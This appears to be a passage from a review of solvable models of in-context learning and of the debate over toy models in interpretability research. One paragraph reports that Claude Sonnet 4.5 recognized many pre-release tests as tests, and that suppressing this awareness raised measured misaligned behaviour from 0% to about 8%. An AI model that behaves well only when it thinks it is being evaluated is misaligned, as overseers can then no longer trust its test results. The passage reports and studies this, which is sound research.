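So far, every training prompt has had a new hidden vector. Raventós and colleagues instead drew the vectors from a fixed list and found a threshold in the length of the list. According to the summary by Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, a transformer trained on a list below the threshold behaved like a statistician who considers only the vectors on the list, while one trained on a longer list came close to the best estimate for an arbitrary vector. In one dimension, a transformer of the kind that considers only its list, trained on the slopes 1 and 3, would answer with slope 3 after many clear examples of slope 2.5.

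Lu and colleagues derived such a change for linear attention. Their network trains on n prompts of ℓ pairs each, with k vectors on the list. The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussians and the labels are noisy. They set one block of value weights to zero, which turns training into ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression has an explicit solution, and random matrix theory gives its average error when the dimension d is very large and ℓ/d, k/d and n/d² stay fixed. The network predicts well for vectors on the list, but it predicts well for new vectors only when the list is long.

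In the simplest case, with many long prompts, the change is sharp and occurs at k = d, according to *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A rough argument explains why it occurs there. If k is smaller than d, the listed vectors span only k dimensions. Responding to the part of w outside that span doesn't reduce the training loss, so the penalty keeps the unused weights at zero. On average, a fraction k/d of a new random vector's squared length lies inside the span. With 25 listed vectors in 100 dimensions, the network therefore misses 75% of the signal in a new task. With 100 or more, the list spans the whole space, so the network misses none of the signal.

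On this argument, a linear network memorizes the space its training tasks span rather than the individual tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. They proved that linear attention trained on hidden vectors from two perpendicular subspaces also handles vectors that lie between them, although no training vector did. If it is trained on only one subspace, the error grows with the angle θ between that subspace and the test vector. For long, noise-free prompts, the layer misses a share sin²θ of the signal, or 25% at 30 degrees.

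Kwon and colleagues found similar behavior in a GPT-2 network trained on curves. Each training prompt used multiples of only one of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx), but the network predicted mixtures of all three with negligible error. A network trained only on multiples of cos(πx) predicted less accurately as the other two waves contributed more. A network can therefore appear to generalize broadly when the new tasks are combinations of those it was trained on.

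The number of prompts, n, matters separately from the number of tasks. In the theory of Lu and colleagues, the error on new tasks falls, rises to a peak and falls again as n grows, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks when n is about equal to the number of trainable weights in the network, roughly d². At that point the network has just enough weights to fit its training data, including the noise.

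### How the solution forms

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the training path as well as its end point. Their task is slightly different, because each y is a vector, y = Wx, with a new matrix W for each task. The prediction contains a product of two trainable matrices, as in the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, and the same logistic equation appears. For an input direction with variance s, the strength a of the learned response follows

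da/dt = 2s² a(1 − s*a), with s* = ((N + 1)s + tr Λ)/N

in suitable units of time. It settles at 1/s*, which agrees with the solution of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett.

The learning speed depends on the square of the variance because the variance affects both the pairs and the query. With long prompts and a starting value of a = 0.001, Mainali and Teixeira's formula gives a learning time of about 0.78 for a direction with variance 2 and about 3.45 for one with variance 1, so the loss again falls in steps.

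Like the solution of Saxe and colleagues, this one assumes balanced and aligned starting weights and a small learning rate. It also assumes long prompts and task matrices W that all stretch the input space along the same axes as the input covariance. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that the separation into fast and slow directions also occurs in nonlinear transformers, and point to a similar loss curve in a network learning modular arithmetic. That comparison is only qualitative, and plateaus in the loss can have other causes.

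Training on a finite set of prompts also has an exact solution if the value matrix stays fixed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) sets this matrix to the identity and trains only the combined key and query matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights, so each component of the weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate given by an eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the training data. This removes the plateaus that come from multiplying two small weights, but the formula holds for a given training set with any number of inputs, pairs and prompts.

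In Bai and Huang's experiments with 10 inputs and 100 pairs per prompt, a network trained on 10 prompts fitted them almost perfectly while its test loss rose. With 100 training prompts, the test loss fell throughout training. The transition between these outcomes is gradual, and they state that it isn't a phase transition in the strict sense, which would require the limit of infinite size.

Bai and Huang's result also differs somewhat from the transition that Lu and colleagues describe. Bai and Huang give every training prompt its own hidden vector, so adding prompts also adds tasks. Their small training set already had 10 tasks in 10 dimensions, and the simplest version of Lu and colleagues' theory places the transition where those two numbers are equal. The network still memorized, because 10 prompts are too few to determine 110 weights. The result therefore looks more like ordinary overfitting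 than an effect of too little variety among the tasks.

### Repeating the step

One gradient step is rarely enough when the inputs vary, but a network can take more steps by using more layers or by running the same layer repeatedly. Von Oswald and colleagues report that deeper networks trained on regression match a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) treat repeated use of one layer as a model of chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Their layer estimates the hidden vector, appends the estimate to the prompt and then improves it.

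The earlier example shows when this helps. With η = 0.4, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.4 × (average of x²). The table gives the prediction after different numbers of steps when all inputs, including the query, are multiplied by c.

| c | Right answer | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
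| 2 | 12 | 48 | −96 | about −709,000 |

Extra steps correct moderate mismatches but amplify large ones. Takanami and Pehlevan show that this can happen even when the training and test prompts come from the same distribution, because the inputs in a prompt vary by chance and a layer trained on too few tasks learns an inaccurate update.

They derived the error after any number of steps for very many dimensions, assuming uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, noise-free test prompts and a layer with only one trainable block. Without noise or a penalty on large weights, and with twice as many pairs as dimensions, the layer needs more than 3.5 training tasks per dimension for long chains to converge. With half as many pairs as dimensions, it needs about six, and the error still levels off above zero because the pairs don't determine the whole vector. At ten tasks per dimension, about 56% of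 the initial squared error remains, however long the chain.

Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same pattern in networks with softmax attention, though only on this synthetic task. A language model's intermediate steps are sentences rather than estimates of a vector, so the thresholds don't apply directly.

### When the rule is not linear

Letey and colleagues extended Lu and colleagues' theory to rules of the form y = f(w·x), where f is a fixed nonlinear function. They showed that linear attention learns only the linear part of f and that the rest of f acts as extra noise. For a standard normal variable z, the linear part is a₁z, where a₁ = E[z f(z)].

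For f(z) = z³, a₁ is 3. The linear part has variance 9 and the whole function has variance 15, so 60% of the variance is learnable and the other 40% is noise. The learnable share is about 85% for a sine and zero for f(z) = z². It is zero for z² because an input and its negative have the same label, so their contributions to Σ y_i x_i cancel. Longer prompts or more varied tasks don't change this.

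The result assumes the same large-dimension limit as before, Gaussian inputs, and hidden vectors of nearly equal length. The limit it sets applies only to one block. Garg and colleagues had found that full transformers can learn small ReLU networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt. Letey and colleagues note that variants of linear attention are becoming more common in real models, usually with additions such as gating, so the surrounding layers would have to supply the nonlinear part.

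### Tests on pretrained language models

All of these networks trained on regression prompts, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and develops in-context learning as a by-product. In 2023, Dai and colleagues nevertheless argued that GPT models perform gradient descent when they learn from examples in the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the theory shows only that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent. They used LLaMA-7B to test whether pretraining on text produces such weights.

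Shen and colleagues tested the gradient-descent account by changing the order of the examples. Batch gradient descent and the linear-attention formula both sum the contributions of all examples, so order doesn't affect the result. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight news items labelled by topic, in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more with the order than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when fine-tuning processed the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent but not an approximate one, because a model that reads from left to right could perform something like a gradient step and still weight early and late examples differently.

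They also directly compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four classification datasets. They either put one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on those examples for 200 passes. Fine-tuning changed either the whole model or just the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested the hidden linear model might be. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and fine-tuning needed far more data to become accurate. On the news items, the ten most likely next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between prompts with the same examples in different orders.

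| Dataset | Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | News topic | 42% | 69% |
| CB | Inference between sentences | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | Inference between sentences | 36% | 65% |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against a hidden linear model inside the activations. Two hundred passes over eight examples can easily cause overfitting, while the theory concerns only one or a few steps. The hidden model also need not correspond to any single value matrix. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible sub-models. They also acknowledge that claiming an equivalence for every task may be too strong, and that it would be more reasonable to claim one only for certain tasks or numbers of examples.

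Shen and colleagues' comparison of weights is less convincing. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's matrices are much denser. But rotating the activations and adjusting the matrices to match would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues make a better objection, that the construction divides by the number of examples, N, with no explanation of how a model would obtain it.

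Random labels provide another test of the gradient-descent account. If the labels in a regression prompt are random, the terms of Σ y_i x_i cancel on average and the prediction carries no information. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which random labels reduced the in-context performance of language models only slightly. This suggests that the examples often help a model recognize a task it has already learned rather than learn a new rule. Shen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why a few examples in a prompt achieve what takes hundreds in fine-tuning.

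Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, found that language models do use numbers attached to examples. Their prompts contained earlier outputs together with their scores. They constructed attention weights that imitate REINFORCE, a training method that makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. In several large language models, the scores shifted outputs towards the highly rated examples, and attention to an example correlated strongly with its score. A model that simply imitates the best example would show both effects, so the experiment supports the predicted behaviour more than the proposed algorithm. It also concerns scored text rather than regression.

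Lu and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on which algorithm full transformers implement, even on synthetic regression. Akyürek and colleagues saw gradient descent only in small networks and something closer to least squares in larger ones. Fu and colleagues found signs of a faster algorithm that resembles Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. These results make it less surprising that researchers didn't find plain gradient descent in LLaMA-7B.

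Experiments on networks trained on synthetic tasks support the effect of task diversity well. Raventós and colleagues observed it before the theory existed, Lu and colleagues confirmed the predicted growth of the required number of tasks in full transformers, and Kwon and colleagues found the effect of the span in GPT-2 networks. The evidence from language data is less direct. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which in-context learning generally solved only tasks like those in the training data. This fits the idea that the training tasks set the limits, but the study doesn't test for a threshold. Kwon and colleagues attribute the wider abilities of large models to diverse training text, but this is a hypothesis. Ordinary text isn't divided into tasks, so it is unclear how to count k or d for a language model.

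## The dispute over whether solvable models are worth studying

Researchers disagree about what the differences between solvable models and language models mean. Some theorists expect the study of solvable models to grow into a science like physics. Some interpretability researchers think that too much of this work is never applied to the models that matter. Others ask when a finding about one network should hold for another.

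### The argument from physics

The most ambitious case for solvable models comes from Simon and colleagues, who published it in April 2026. They propose a theory called learning mechanics, which would predict the average behaviour of networks during and after training. Their argument rests on these premises:

- Nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the architecture, the data and the update rule, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not missing laws.
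- Complex systems often behave like much simpler ones, because most of their details don't affect their large-scale properties.
- Researchers can solve some of the simpler systems exactly.

If these premises hold, researchers can learn from solved networks which mechanisms to look for in large ones. The doubtful premise is that the details a solvable model omits have little effect on how large networks behave. The harmonic oscillator and the Ising model, two of the physical models that Simon and colleagues cite, support this premise in different ways.

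A harmonic oscillator is any system whose restoring force grows in proportion to its displacement, such as a weight on a spring. As *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026) recounts, physics students first meet it in pendulums and later in electromagnetism and quantum field theory. It keeps returning because of a general fact about stable resting points. If V(x) is the energy of a system that rests at x₀, the slope of V is zero there, so for small displacements

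V(x) ≈ V(x₀) + ½V″(x₀)(x − x₀)²

For small swings, a pendulum's energy is approximately that of a harmonic oscillator, and the neglected terms show when the approximation fails. When a pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, its true period is only 0.2% longer than the oscillator formula predicts, but at 90 degrees it is 18% longer.

The closest counterpart in deep learning is the lazy regime, an approximation that also holds only for small movements, here of the weights. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it roughly describes language model fine-tuning. But it treats features as fixed, so it can't explain where the features that interpretability researchers study come from.

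The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Above a critical temperature, the overall alignment disappears. Liquids and gases seem unrelated to magnets, but they too become indistinguishable at a critical temperature T_c. Just below it, the difference between their densities shrinks approximately as

(T_c − T)^0.33

Water reaches its critical point at 374 °C and carbon dioxide at 31 °C, yet both have the same critical exponent as the magnetization of the three-dimensional Ising model. Physicists call this universality. The forces between molecules affect the critical temperature but not the exponent.

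The exponent does depend on the number of dimensions. Lars Onsager's exact solution from 1944 is for the two-dimensional Ising model, where the exponent is 1/8. Someone who applied that number to water would expect the density difference between liquid and vapor to shrink by 8% when the distance to the critical temperature halves, but it shrinks by about 20%. Physicists can rely on the Ising model because they know which details matter, but deep learning theorists don't know this about neural networks.

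### Which details wash out in networks

Even in physics, some properties are not universal. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a sceptical review of the case for learning mechanics, notes that behaving like a gas is highly generic, while a material's resistance to fracture can depend on the particular sample. Neural networks probably have both kinds of property. The average interference in a large superposition autoencoder is predictable, even though individual overlaps are arbitrary. How a language model adds numbers, however, can depend on its tokenizer.

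The clearest success so far concerns the learning rate. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at every size. The maximal update parameterization, or µP, rescales the starting weights and learning rates with width. This keeps the best base learning rate nearly constant, so engineers can tune it on a small network and use it in a large one. The theory behind µP describes the infinite-width limit, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical widths.

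Researchers could test other quantities in the same way, by changing one detail, such as the activation function or the random seed, and measuring the effect at several network sizes. If the detail stops mattering in large networks, its effect should shrink as the networks grow.

Simon and colleagues state a broader form of the premise as the Discretization Hypothesis, under which practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks a general benefit they could not get any other way. Nobody has yet proved it or even made it precise. It also concerns performance, and two networks with the same loss can work differently inside.

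The evidence about internal representations is less clear. In several studies, larger and better models had more similar representations, even when one model processed images and the other text. But Simon and colleagues note that this convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

The argument that large networks are simple because they are large also counts against some toy models, since a network with two hidden dimensions may have peculiarities that large ones lack. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of realistic ones. Peculiarities of small size are less of a concern for models solved in the limit of infinite size, such as the Persian Rug autoencoder.

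### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to replace interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena that need explaining, as they did with induction heads and Fourier features. Theorists would explain how such mechanisms form, and would work out when four common assumptions hold:

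- features correspond to directions in activation space;
- features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network;
- each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs;
- complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

*Quick Paper Review* objects that learning mechanics gives researchers no hope of understanding the algorithms a particular network has learned. It also calls the practical applications weak. It argues that even µP, the main exception, could have come from experiments or a simple toy model, and reports that engineers told the reviewer academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models.

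Simon and colleagues concede part of this in advance. They write that mathematics alone can't settle questions of meaning, and invite readers to try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. They reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. They thus defend solvable models as a source of tools and concepts, but give up the stronger hope that solving enough of them would explain a given language model.

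They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably work with AI on the main advances, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The reviewer calls this their weakest reply, largely because the reviewer doubts how useful the present work is.

### The case against untested toy models

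Neel Nanda, who led the reverse-engineering of the modular addition network, told The Inside View that he had seen detailed research proposals that used toy models to form elegant hypotheses but included no step for checking them in real language models (*Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, published 21 September 2023). He called this omission "a really crucial mistake" because real models are "messy and ugly and cursed".

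The argument is that elegance in a toy model is weak evidence about a messy system, so a proposal is incomplete until someone tests it on that system. This argument doesn't count against toy models that researchers do test. In the same interview, Nanda said induction heads were one of the best demonstrations that "tiny toy models can teach us real things". Researchers discovered them in a two-layer transformer, and Nanda later found them in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

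One reader objected that a toy model may have characteristics that current language models lack but more advanced ones will develop, so a test on current models could reject a hypothesis too early. That is possible, but the objection protects almost any hypothesis from failure unless the hypothesis's proponents say which future models should confirm it. Nanda's team later gave a similar reason for caution about models that might reason in vectors instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but hard to study productively while nobody knows what they will look like.

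Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, made a different criticism in early 2023, writing that a misunderstanding of the field's goal had led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". Casper described mechanistic interpretability as turning a network into a program that people can read, and argued that toy problems are fundamentally easier than real ones. In Casper's view, writing simple programs for search or modular addition is not much progress towards writing programs automatically. Casper accepted that toy problems had often led to useful theories elsewhere in science, but argued that the work should at some point produce tools that compete with other engineering methods. After about six years of research on circuits, Casper saw no clear trend in that direction.

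Defenders of toy problems reply that these problems need few resources, are open to more researchers and help isolate one difficulty at a time. A new method may need such a setting before it can compete with established ones. Superposition is probably the best counterexample to Casper's charge. *Quick Paper Review* argues that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production.

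However, the use of sparse autoencoders in production doesn't show that they beat simpler tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model recognized many of the tests as tests and behaved well in them. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler steering method. They are also based more on the general idea that features overlap than on any exact solution, so their success would support toy models more than closed-form mathematics.

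Casper later acknowledged at least one example at the low end of useful engineering, but still saw no net benefit for safety.

### The turn towards pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's views have changed more. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models but still expected partial understanding to help alongside other methods. On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

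The team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it. It adopted this approach partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team had judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, and learned little about whether they made models easier to understand. Concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

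*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small from the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team doesn't reject projects that use these models, but it asks for a more convincing goal and proxy task.

This standard is harder to meet than Nanda's in 2023. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking it, and solvable models are good at producing such predictions. But the understanding must also contribute to the larger goal. A theorist could correctly predict when a circuit will form in a large model and still fail this second condition. Casper had set a similar condition, and the team credits him, among others, with making many of its points earlier.

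One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from undirected research, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The team replies that this might be true and that some researchers should work this way, but that interpretability already attracts too many people who prefer curiosity-driven work. It suggests setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then deciding whether to continue. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

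The two sides also agree on some points. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda and Casper both co-authored, lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current decomposition methods among the field's problems. Nanda's team also considers superposition worth pursuing if future AI differs greatly from current language models, because the topic has stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

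### When a finding carries over

Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) breaks this problem down into five ways a mechanism in one model may match one in another: its function, its position in the network, when it develops, its relations to other components, and its configuration, meaning its geometry in the weights or activations.

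The claim that networks add with Fourier features shows why the distinction helps.

| Axis | Modular addition network | Language models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Periodic neurons compute sums that wrap around | Periodic neurons help compute ordinary sums | Partial |
| Position | Too few layers for a useful prediction | Mostly middle layers | No test |
| Development | Test accuracy jumps late in training | Arithmetic neurons accumulate gradually in Pythia-6.9B, but the earliest stage is unobserved | Not shown |
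| Relations | Number circles feed a sum, which feeds the answer scores | Similar sequence in GPT-J | Approximate |
| Configuration | Circles with frequencies that vary between runs | Circles with periods suited to base ten | Shape, not periods |

People who disagree about whether the toy model generalized may therefore be talking about different rows. For Trott, two mechanisms must at least match in function, and agreement on other axes adds confidence that they are really alike.

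Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which form half of the induction circuit. The test covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. Strong attention to the previous token emerged around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention over training. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, even between seeds of the same model. The experiment measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions.

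The Pythia experiment tests an easy case of generalization, because it changed the models' size and starting weights but not their training data. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and going from a toy model to a language model changes all three. Agreement among the Pythia models is therefore weak evidence that a result from artificial data will hold for text.

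Trott also considers whether automated tools will make such criteria unnecessary by finding the circuits in each new model directly, and replies that researchers would still need a way to describe what those circuits have in common. That is a reason to keep the axes as a vocabulary, but the axes don't predict which mechanisms will recur. To predict this, Trott suggests looking for mechanisms that work directly on tokens and help predict the next one. Induction heads meet both conditions. Modular addition is a weaker candidate because it concerns numbers rather than tokens and rarely helps predict ordinary text.
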